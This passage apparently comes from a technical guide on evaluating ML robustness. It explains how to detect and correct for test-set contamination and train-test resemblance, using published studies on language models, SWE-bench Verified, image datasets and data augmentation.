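The best evidence that the tool has not seen a message is a date in the company's log showing that the message is newer than the tool's training. The company needs to know when the last training of any kind ended, because many vendors take another developer's language model and train it further on their own examples. Such a vendor may know its own examples well but have little idea what the original model trained on.

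A developer's statement that it removed a test set from the training data is weaker evidence. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, point out that bugs can make this filtering fail, that developers may check only some benchmarks, and that outsiders have to trust the developer's statement. A list of training sources that doesn't mention the test set doesn't rule out leakage either, because a listed source, such as a large web crawl, may contain a copy.

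### Searching the training data

Some developers publish their training data, which a tester can search for runs of words that also appear in the test inputs. A whole matching message is direct evidence of overlap, but partial matches need closer reading. For example, Oren and colleagues note that the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a search may report contamination when the training data contains only the passages and not the questions and answers.

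A search that finds nothing rules out only copies with the same wording. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir et al., 2025) cites earlier work showing that such searches miss paraphrases and translations of test examples. "Forward the payroll file to this address" and "send the salary spreadsheet here" are the same attack but share only the word "the". The search also can't cover data that the developer used but didn't publish.

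### Testing for the published order of a benchmark

A tester who doesn't have the training data has to look for traces of it in the system's outputs. One such trace is the order of the examples, which is usually fixed in a public benchmark's file. If the examples are exchangeable, a language model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than other orders. A model that was trained on the file may have memorised the order.

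In the simplest version of Oren and colleagues' test, the tester computes the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, and then in m shuffled orders:

p = (1 + number of shuffled orders more likely than the published one) / (m + 1)

As with the conformal p-value, p can't be lower than 1/(m + 1). To get smaller p-values with less computation, Oren and colleagues divide the file into about 50 blocks of consecutive examples. For each block, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled orders from the log probability of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

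The test needs log probabilities from the model, the published order of the file, and exchangeable examples. The examples are not exchangeable if they are numbered or if related ones are grouped together, because even a model that never saw the file would then assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

Oren and colleagues trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in a billion, but none of the three that appeared once. In further experiments, detection became reliable at about four copies.

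Oren and colleagues then tested four existing models on eight public benchmarks. Only one result stood out, a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on the science benchmark ARC-Easy. With about 30 tests, there is a 3% chance of at least one p-value this low by luck, and they don't treat the result as proof. They also found mild signs that Llama 2 and Mistral had been trained on parts of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. But they had dropped 14 of its 57 files because the order of those files looked suspicious even when tested on models that couldn't have seen them, so the test's guarantee no longer holds for the remaining files.

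*MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports more detections. At a threshold of 0.001, the test flagged four multilingual benchmarks (PAWS-X, XCOPA, XQUAD and XRISAWOZ) for instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. XQUAD asks several questions about each passage, and if the tested file kept those together, its examples weren't exchangeable, which could cause a false detection. But the test did not flag the base version of Gemma, which should also have assigned a higher probability to a grouped order.

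A negative result doesn't rule out that the system trained on a single copy of the data, a paraphrased copy, or the same examples in a different order. The company can't use this test because nobody published its messages in a fixed order and the screening tool reads them one at a time.

### LLM dataset inference

Other tests use membership scores, numbers that tend to differ between text a model trained on and text it didn't. The simplest is the model's loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to each next token. But loss is also low on predictable text the model has never seen.

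In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) examined Min-K%, a more refined score based only on the least likely tokens in a passage. The AUC for separating training from non-training passages was about 0.7 on a dataset where the training passages were older. When both sets came from the same period, the AUC was close to 0.5, no better than guessing.

A score that is nearly useless for one passage may still show a difference when averaged over a thousand. Maini and colleagues therefore ask whether a model trained on a dataset as a whole:

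1. Take a suspect set and a comparison set that the model can't have trained on. An author might use published chapters as the suspect set and unpublished drafts as the comparison set. Divide each set into parts A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every example in the A parts. Some compare the loss with another model's loss or with how far a compression program can shrink the text. Others measure how the loss changes after someone adds typos or synonyms.
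3. Fit a linear regression that combines the 52 scores into one number, aiming for 0 on suspect examples and 1 on comparison examples. This step is necessary because different scores work for different kinds of text.
4. Apply the same formula to the B parts and use a one-sided t-test to check whether the suspect examples have a lower average. A p-value below 0.1 counts as evidence of training.

The last step needs fresh examples because, with 52 scores to choose from, the regression can nearly always find a combination that separates the examples it was fitted on. If each B part has n examples and the combined scores have standard deviation s in both, the test statistic is

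t = (comparison average − suspect average) / (s × √(2/n))

Maini and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. With 1,000 examples per set, the method detected training on each of the 20 parts of the Pile tested. It raised no false alarms when they compared two sets that the model had never seen.

The test has three requirements. The two sets must be IID, meaning independent draws from the same distribution. The model must not have seen the comparison set, so the set's owner must have kept it private. The tester also needs the model's losses, which many commercial services don't provide.

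### How a difference in topic or date leads to a false accusation

Suppose the company suspects that a language model trained on 500 of its e-mails from 2024. For comparison, the company uses 500 e-mails from 2026 that it has never shared. It opened the Helsinki office between the two periods, so the newer e-mails contain many Finnish names, which are hard for the model to predict. The model trained on neither set, but its average loss is 3.0 on the older e-mails and 3.2 on the newer ones, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in each set.

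If the company uses loss as its only score, t is 0.2 / √(2/500), or about 3.2, and the p-value is about 0.0008. The company would accuse the developer of training on its e-mails even though the only difference between the two sets is Helsinki. Collecting more data makes this worse. With 100 e-mails in each set the p-value is about 0.08, and with 1,000 it is about 0.000004.

Maini and colleagues showed the same effect with real data. They took Wikipedia articles that the Pythia models had not trained on and compared them with articles written after 2023, which the models couldn't have trained on either. Min-K% picked out the older articles as training data with an AUC of 0.7.

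Matching the dates and topics may not be enough. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and trained a Pythia model further on 450 of them. They then ran dataset inference on two groups of posts that the model had not seen. The method produced a false positive in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less, even though a text classifier could barely tell the two groups apart (AUC between 0.52 and 0.59).

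Zhao and colleagues explain that each post has its own topic, and that the gap grew when they took more passages from each post. This is probably the clustering problem from "How many inputs are enough", because the t-test treats passages from the same post as independent. They also warn that an accuser could exploit the weakness by supplying a dissimilar comparison set.

An earlier form of dataset inference, designed to show that someone had stolen a classifier or its training data, had a similar problem. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved, and confirmed in experiments, that the method can wrongly identify an independent model as stolen when that model was trained on different examples from the same distribution. A thief could also avoid detection by training the stolen model to resist small alterations of its inputs, which reduced accuracy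 by about 6 to 13 percentage points.

### Using synthetic comparison data

Few people have a private comparison set that closely matches the suspect set, so Zhao and colleagues generate one in a method called post-hoc dataset inference. They cut the suspect documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them, and train a language model on some of them. They split each remaining passage in two and have the model write a new ending for the first half. The real endings become the suspect set, and the generated endings are used as the comparison set.

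Generated text is never quite like real text, so ordinary dataset inference would detect that difference and give a positive result whether or not the model had trained on the real text. To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues train two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, while the other also uses membership scores from the suspect model. If that model trained on the real endings, the scores should help the second classifier do better than the first, which the researchers check with a one-sided t-test.

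This only works if the generated text is very close to the original. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the posts, a classifier could tell the paraphrases from real posts with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 used words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" so often. The AUC was 0.52 when they used generated endings instead.

On the blog posts, the method gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts it hadn't. At a threshold of 0.05, it also gave the right answer for all 16 parts of the Pile that Zhao and colleagues tested. They write that every p-value for unseen data was above 0.1, but their results show four between 0.06 and 0.09. Those four would be false positives at the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used.

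### The CoDeC score

Zawalski and colleagues' method, CoDeC (contamination detection via context), needs no comparison set. It relies on language models' tendency to predict a text better after reading similar texts. A model that has already trained on the dataset gains less from another example of it, and the extra example may even disrupt what the model has memorised.

For each example x in the dataset, the tester computes the model's average log probability per token, first for x alone and then for x with another example from the same dataset placed before it. Let Δ(x) be the second figure minus the first. For N examples:

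CoDeC score = (number of examples with Δ(x) < 0) / N

If the extra example lowers the model's confidence on 870 of 1,000 questions, the score is 87%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most datasets that a model hasn't seen score below 20%, but some reach 60%. The researchers therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers. As few as 100 examples give a stable score.

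In the main experiment, the score separated datasets the models had trained on from those they hadn't with an AUC of 99.9%. This comparison may have been easy, because the unseen datasets all appeared after the models' training ended and so also differed in date. In a better test, the researchers trained models further on datasets they had chosen, and the scores for those datasets rose above 90%.

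But the score also rose for related data. After Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on some MMLU questions, the score was high for MMLU questions the model had never seen. They say that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data. A low score doesn't rule it out either, since adding labels or changing the spacing can lower the score even for training data.

CoDeC still needs token probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only the model's written answers. The method trains copies of several other language models on the suspect dataset, then checks whether the tested model's answers are closer to those of the trained copies or the originals.

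The originals are needed because a model can come close to the expected answer without having trained on it. On 1,773 questions about supplied passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo came very close to the expected answer 135 times before training on the dataset and 151 times afterwards. On 2,136 classification tasks, the number rose from 168 to 869. Zhou and colleagues report few errors, but the method became unreliable when a developer had trained the model on less than half of the dataset.

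### The 2026 audit

In June 2026, Zarzecki and colleagues tested dataset inference, the post-hoc version and CoDeC on 25 language models whose training data they knew. Each evaluation asked whether a method could tell if a model had trained on one split of one dataset. The methods were right in 201 of 335 evaluations, or 60%:

| Models and data | Dataset inference | Post-hoc version | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
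| 4 Pythia models, parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| 3 OLMo 2 models, public benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| 7 medical models, exam questions | 18 of 28 | not tested | 11 of 28 |
| 11 Polish models, later training data | 47 of 66 | not tested | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

The right answer was "not trained" in 220 of the 335 evaluations. A tester who always gave that answer would have been right more often than the three methods combined. Only dataset inference beat this rule, with 105 right answers against 96.

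Dataset inference detected 23 of the 48 cases in which a model had trained on the data. It never flagged a held-out split, but it flagged 14 of the 24 training splits that the models had not trained on. For example, OLMo 2's developers trained it on the questions in the training split of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but not on those of MMLU or the reading benchmark DROP. Dataset inference flagged all three benchmarks for all three sizes of the model. Zarzecki and colleagues used each benchmark's test split as the comparison set, and they suggest that the training and test splits may differ in difficulty or style.

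The same problem may explain the Polish results. Dataset inference flagged one collection as training data for all 11 models, although only three had trained on it. It also missed 11 of 12 cases of training on two other collections, and Zarzecki and colleagues attribute these misses to the small number of examples. On the medical models, it missed every case of training on the exam questions in MedQA. On the Pile, their results show that it missed the part drawn from web pages at all four model sizes, although Zarzecki and colleagues write that it separated the splits at every size.

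The post-hoc version detected only one of 19 cases of training and gave four false positives. Its score of 13 out of 15 on OLMo 2 looks good mainly because "not trained" was the right answer in 12 of those cases. Zarzecki and colleagues attribute the poor results to the small amount of data. They had only 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile. The generated endings were also so unlike the real ones that a classifier could separate them by text alone, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90, which left little for membership scores to add.

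When Zarzecki and colleagues switched to the comparison sets that Zhao and colleagues had released, whose generator had trained on far more text, this AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. Correct answers on the Pile rose from 12 to 23 out of 32, with no false positives, although the method still missed nine of 16 cases of training. The length of the generated text may also explain part of the original failure. Zarzecki and colleagues generated endings of 128 tokens, whereas Zhao and colleagues had limited whole passages to 64 because longer ones were less realistic.

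CoDeC flagged every split of the Pile, whether the models had trained on it or not. Zawalski and colleagues' experiment with MMLU had already shown that the score can't separate two similar splits, so the audit tests CoDeC against a standard that its developers didn't claim it met. The audit also counts inconclusive scores, those between 60% and 80%, as wrong answers. The GSM8K results are stronger evidence against CoDeC. All three OLMo 2 models had trained on GSM8K's training questions, but CoDeC's score for those questions fell from 86% for the smallest model to 56% for the next and 17% for the largest. For the largest model, CoDeC gave the unseen test questions a higher score than the training questions.

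A year before the audit, Maini and Dziedzic, who had helped develop dataset inference, were among the researchers who reported that it gave false positives on the blog posts. They saw synthetic comparison data as the remedy, but the audit suggests that this works only with much more text than a typical benchmark contains.

Zarzecki and colleagues also tried dataset inference and CoDeC on models whose training data isn't fully known. Dataset inference flagged GSM8K's training questions for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 but not for Google's Gemma 3, which also had lower CoDeC scores. They infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma 3 on those questions. This is weak evidence, because dataset inference missed more than half of the known cases of training. A correct flag wouldn't mean that a developer had cheated, since GSM8K's training questions are meant for training.

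## Copies of held-out examples in the training data

The tests in "Checking whether the system has already seen the held-out data" can at best show that a system trained on some of the held-out examples. How much this changes the results depends on how many held-out examples have copies in the training data and how much better the system does on them.

### How copies change a score

Let d be the share of held-out examples that also appear in the training data, a the system's accuracy on the new examples, and m its accuracy on the copies. Then

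measured accuracy = (1 − d)a + dm

The copies raise the measured accuracy above a by d(m − a). In the earlier example of the 60 copied attacks, d was 30%, a was 70% and m was 100%, so the copies added 0.3 × 30 = 9 percentage points.

The formula applies separately to clean and robust accuracy. Suppose 10% of a held-out split consists of copies, and a system gets 80% of the new examples and all of the copies right. Its clean accuracy measures as 82%. What happens to the robustness gap depends on whether the system still recognises the copies after the tester alters them:

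| | New examples | Copies | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 100% | 82% |
| Robust accuracy, if the system mostly recognises altered copies | 50% | 90% | 54% |
| Robustness gap | 30 points | 10 points | 28 points |
| Robust accuracy, if it knows only the exact copies | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Robustness gap | 30 points | 50 points | 32 points |

The gap on new examples is 30 points in both cases. If the system loses less accuracy on copies than on new examples, the copies shrink the measured gap and make the system look less fragile than it is. If it loses more, they widen the gap and make it look more fragile.

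Copies are likely to hide fragility when the developer used adversarial training, which trains a system on versions of its training examples altered to cause errors. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way. Under attack, it classified about 97% of its training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so the attack lowered accuracy on new images by about 40 points. If a tenth of the test images had been copies of training images, the measured drop would have been about 36 points.

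This effect can grow as training continues. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), errors under attack keep falling on the training images late in training but rise on the test images.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained small language models on web text to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, a collection of 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the scores, but about 100 copies raised them close to the maximum.

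When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, models trained on copies of the problems solved almost none of them. Models trained without the copies couldn't solve the problems in any form. A tester without this comparison might wrongly conclude that the first group could do mathematics but were very fragile. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger models, which can solve many such problems without having seen them.

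### How much a copied example helps

For *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), Sharma ran each experiment twice on the same data, once correctly and once with a deliberate leak. Sharma used eight tabular datasets, three kinds of classifier, five random splits and five kinds of leak, for a total of 600 paired comparisons. To test the effect of copies, Sharma added a random 20% of the test rows and their labels to the training data and left the test set unchanged.

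| Leak | Change in AUC (points) | 95% interval | Datasets where AUC rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoding with test labels | +2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 | 8 of 8 |
| Feature selection with test labels | +1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 | 7 of 8 |
| Copies of 20% of test rows | +1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 | 7 of 8 |
| Scaling with test rows | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 4 of 8 |
| Filling in missing values with test rows | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 | 2 of 8 |

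Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average label of the rows in that category. Feature selection keeps the columns that best predict the label. Target encoding leaked the test labels into the inputs, and feature selection leaked them into the choice of inputs. Scaling and filling in missing values used the test rows but not their labels, and had almost no effect.

Sharma added a meaningless category to create the target-encoding leak and columns of random noise to create the feature-selection leak, so the sizes of these leaks may not be typical. The target-encoding leak was also much larger when categories were small, because each row's own label made up more of the category's average. With logistic regression, the leak added 5.87 points when a category had about two rows and 0.61 points when it had about 50.

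Copies added 2.55 points for random forests, 1.35 for a nearest-neighbour classifier and 0.65 for logistic regression. A random forest can make a rule that covers only a few rows, whereas logistic regression fits one formula to all of them, so a single copied row has little influence on it. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) also found that copies help most when a model can memorise individual rows.

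The effect of copies also depended on the dataset. They added 4.82 points on a difficult synthetic dataset with a clean AUC of 0.735, but almost nothing on datasets of wines and irises where the clean AUC was already above 0.99. This follows from the formula, because m can't be much higher than a when a is already close to 100%.

Sharma also reports that copies raised accuracy by 1.18 points on average. Since d was 20%, accuracy on the copied rows must have risen by about 6 points if accuracy on the other rows stayed the same. We can't do the same calculation with AUC, because it is based on pairs of one positive and one negative example. If a fifth of the positive examples and a fifth of the negative examples are copies, 36% of the pairs contain at least one copy.

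Sharma didn't test neural networks, so these figures are a poor guide to them. The benchmark also covers only exact copies, and several of its datasets are so easy that scores had little room to improve.

### Near copies in image datasets

Popular image datasets contain near copies. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used a small neural network to find the most similar training image for each test image in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 clearly different pairs in a row. About 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's had a duplicate in the training set or, in some cases, elsewhere in the test set. Most duplicates were the same photograph with a change in colour, position or size. Another team had reported 8% for CIFAR-10, so the count depends on the method.

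Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images and tested six kinds of network on the old and new test sets. The average error rate rose by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points on CIFAR-100. The 9% to 14% drop in accuracy they report is actually a relative increase in the error rate. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, with only two swapping places on CIFAR-10.

Their results can also be used to check the formula. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-110 network had an error rate of 26.1% on the whole test set and 2.9% on the 891 test images with a duplicate in the training set. From these figures, the formula gives an error rate of 28.3% on the other images. After Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates, the measured rate was 29.2%. The replacement images must therefore have had an error rate of nearly 40%, so they were probably harder than the images that remained. Replacing duplicates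 can thus change the difficulty of the test.

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) covers seven newer or larger datasets. The researchers compared images using CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers. They counted two images as identical if the similarity between their lists was at least 0.98 out of 1, and as nearly identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98.

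To check these thresholds, they searched for 5,000 photographs after rotating, cropping, recolouring or otherwise altering them. The 0.95 threshold gave almost no false matches but found only 16% of the altered photographs. The true overlap is therefore probably higher than they report.

Researchers found overlap in every dataset they examined. In ImageNet's validation set, 1.6% of images were identical to a training image and another 1.8% were nearly identical. They also searched LAION, a collection of about 400 million web images used to train large models. LAION contained copies or near copies of 1.8% of the images in Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, and 10.7% of the test images in OpenImages, a large set of labelled images.

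Ramos and colleagues tested a LAION-trained model on ImageNet's validation images. Its accuracy was 67.7% on the 2,281 images with a near copy in LAION and 53.5% on the rest. Because only 4.6% of the validation images had a near copy, the copies raised the overall score by 0.6 points, to 54.2%. Some of the 14-point difference may not be due to copying, since images that appear often on the web may also be easier to recognise. Running the same test on a model that wasn't trained on LAION would help to separate the two explanations.

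Copies can also lower a score. ImageNet's validation set contains 789 images that are identical to a training image, but 778 of them have a different label in the training set. A ResNet-50 network trained on that set got 29.2% of the 778 right and all of the other 11, whose labels match. Its accuracy on the full validation set was 80.4%, compared with 81.2% when the 789 copies were removed.

Ramos and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised the training labels. Ambiguous images may also explain part of the result. A photograph of a dog on a sofa could reasonably be labelled "dog" or "sofa", so even a network that had never seen it might choose a different label from the one in the dataset.

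### Prior exposure and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Testers of commercial language models usually don't know d or m, and a score can be hard to interpret without them. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024. Each problem comes from a real issue in open-source Python software, and a model solves it if its code passes automated tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, which affect scores in opposite directions.

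The first reason is that some tests reject correct code, which lowers scores whether or not a model has seen the problem. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each one, and found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that was not in the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and another 5.1% had other faults.

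OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%.

The other reason is prior exposure, which raises scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the original fix and used it to guide its questions, and another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some problems. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems this affected or how much it raised scores, so we can't use the formula to correct the scores.

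Prior exposure can also help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a particular version of the software had introduced this parameter.

The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark. The best reported score had risen by about the same amount in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Prior exposure may not explain all 31, because a model can sometimes guess what a test requires.

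The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of exposure and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Finding and removing copies

A tester with access to the training data should search it for exact and near copies of held-out examples, remove those examples from the test, and report the scores with and without them. Ramos and colleagues recommend removing the copies from the training data if possible, but an outsider testing a finished system can only remove the held-out examples. In a robustness test, the tester should remove each copied example together with its altered versions, so that clean and robust accuracy are still measured on the same examples.

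*Training on test data* (2019) reports this comparison for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. Removing near copies, which made up 6% of the test images, lowered the accuracy of four simple classifiers by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. By the formula, the classifiers scored roughly 7 to 15 points higher on the copies than on the other images.

*HRM-Text* (2026) describes a search for runs of 13 or 20 tokens that appear in both the test questions and a language model's training data. The researchers then separately scored questions with little matching text and questions with a lot of it. On the reading benchmark DROP, the larger of their two models scored 81.1 on the 5,904 questions with no matching text, so it could do well without copied text.

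Removing copies can make a split less representative. In CIFAR-100, dropping every test image that had a duplicate would remove 33 of the 100 images of cockroaches but none of the images of buses. The tester can avoid this by adding new images of the same class, as Barz and Denzler did, or by giving each class its original weight when averaging the results.

The search may also miss many copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of the published training data for the language model Olmo 3 for copies in meaning, where learning to solve a training example is enough to solve a test problem. Every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP had at least one such copy, although Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied standard filters to the copies they had found,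 the filters together removed only 0.6% of those for MBPP and 10.9% of those for CodeForces, another programming benchmark.

Training data can contain the answer to a held-out example without containing the example itself. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the model must give the day of the week for a given date. No row from the test dataset appeared in the training data, but 844 unrelated records paired dates with weekdays, so the model could have memorised the answers.

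Removing every copied example from the held-out split may not restore the score the system would have had without leakage. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on exact copies of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 88% on those problems and 87% on the other half, so a tester who removed the copied half would still measure 87%.

The model may have become better at this type of problem, which is a real improvement if the buyer needs that. It didn't improve on a related benchmark of detective stories, but its score there was close to chance, so this is weak evidence against a broader improvement. On MBPP, by contrast, training on exact copies of half the problems raised accuracy by 17 points on that half and only 2 points on the other, so removing the copies would have eliminated most of the inflation.

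A tester who can't search the training data can still calculate limits on how much copies could have changed the results. Suppose the company measures a clean accuracy of 82% and a robust accuracy of 54%, and the vendor's records show that at most 10% of the split could be copies. If the copies are no harder than new examples, clean accuracy on new examples is between 80% and 82%, and robust accuracy is between about 49% and 54%. If altering the copies also doesn't make them easier, the robustness gap on new examples is between 26 and about 31 points.

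## When training and test inputs are made in the same way

Removing every copy of a training message from a held-out split doesn't remove leakage through a shared source or generator, such as the twenty attack templates in the earlier example. The problem is worse if the harmless and malicious messages come from different sources. For example, the vendor and the company might both get their attacks from a program that opens every message with "Dear valued user", and their harmless messages from real inboxes, where nobody writes that. The tool can then score close to 100% on the company's test by checking only the greeting, but miss an attacker who opens with "Hi Anna".

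The greeting is a trace left by the program that wrote the messages. In practice, such traces are usually harder to notice. They include line length, file format and the words a language model tends to use. The system learns them because they predict the right answer in training, and they also predict it in a held-out split made the same way.

### Training on alterations that resemble the test

Developers of image classifiers, for example, often add altered copies of images to the training set, a technique called data augmentation. If they plan to test on ImageNet-C, they are expected to leave its 15 corruptions out of training.

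Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that leaving a test corruption out of training isn't enough. They trained several classifiers without motion blur and tested them on it. Classifiers trained on geometric changes, such as shifted images, did much better than one trained on clean images, while training on colour changes didn't help. The training method overlays several altered copies of an image, and overlaying a few slightly shifted copies looks much like motion blur.

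To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues describe each alteration by its average effect on a neural network's internal representation of an image. Let h(x) be the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer for image x. For an alteration t,

f(t) = average over sample images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

The minimal sample distance (MSD) between an augmentation method and a corruption is

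MSD = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

where the average is over sampled instances c of the corruption. They drew 100,000 augmentations from each method, so a method counts as close to a corruption if even one of the 100,000 has nearly the same effect.

They chose the minimum because a network can learn to handle a corruption from very few examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), the error on noisy images stayed low until the mixture contained almost no noise. The distance between the averages of the two distributions rose steadily as the noise became rarer, so it predicted the error poorly.

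Mintun and colleagues then trained classifiers with all 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between MSD and error was above 0.6. The measure worked badly for a few others, including changes in brightness.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that resemble nothing in the training data. To test this, the researchers made 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They matched the difficulty of the two sets, so that a network with standard training made about as many errors on both, and they fixed the selection method before looking at any results for augmentation. The new set is called ImageNet-C-bar. The table shows error rates, and the gain is the reduction in error compared with standard training:

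| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

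Every augmentation method tested had a higher error rate on the new corruptions, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, lost most of its advantage. It had performed as well as AugMix on ImageNet-C but was about four points worse on the new set. The error rates of five networks that didn't depend mainly on augmentation for their robustness changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, so the new corruptions aren't simply harder.

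The other methods in the table kept more than half of their gain. Li and colleagues, who designed the LAION-C distortions, therefore overstated the result when they later summarised this study as showing that augmentations worked well only because they resembled ImageNet-C. The size of the remaining gain does depend on which corruptions are in the test. With two of the ten removed, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian were only 0.1 and 0.2 points better than standard training.

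*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports more favourable results from comparing augmentation methods on several kinds of test, including the dissimilar corruptions. Every method that sometimes leaves images close to the original produced models that were more robust overall than those trained without augmentation. However, an overall result can't show how much of the improvement comes from resemblance between training and test inputs.

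Mintun and colleagues suggest treating the corruptions themselves as a dataset. Fifteen corruptions make a very small dataset, so developers should hold out some dissimilar kinds for the final test, just as they hold out some images. *MedMNIST-C* (2024), a benchmark of corrupted medical images, includes a cross-validation of this type, in which each fold is a kind of corruption, such as noise, blur or colour changes.

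A buyer can't retrain the system but can ask the vendor which augmentations it used, then test with alterations that look different. If the vendor trained its power-line inspection system on images with white speckles, a small robustness gap under artificial snow is weak evidence of how well the system performs in fog.

### Whether CLIP's robustness comes from familiar images

CLIP and similar models train on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, and nobody decides in advance which styles and corruptions these include. CLIP recognises objects in sketches and paintings far better than models trained on ImageNet's photographs do. This may be because it learned something that carries over to new styles, or because its training data included many sketches and paintings.

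Li and colleagues measured how closely the web collection LAION resembles two robustness tests, ImageNet-C and LAION-C. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images in a network's internal representation and is higher when the sets are less alike. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C. This fits their argument that ImageNet-C's corruptions resemble those in web training data, although more severe distortions could also increase the distance. To measure how much this resemblance improves test results, researchers have to remove the similar images from the training data and train again.

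In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched two training sets for near copies of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings. About 3.1% of the drawings had a near copy in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches with no similar image in LAION and up to 69% on those with a duplicate.

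In one study, researchers combined about 200 million LAION images with ImageNet's training images. They removed about 8.3 million images, each more similar to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet photograph was, and trained CLIP from scratch. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Based on the usual relationship between accuracy on photographs and accuracy on sketches, they expected a model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on photographs, to get about 14% of the sketches right. Removing the most similar images therefore took away only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage, and they concluded that similarity was not the main explanation for it.

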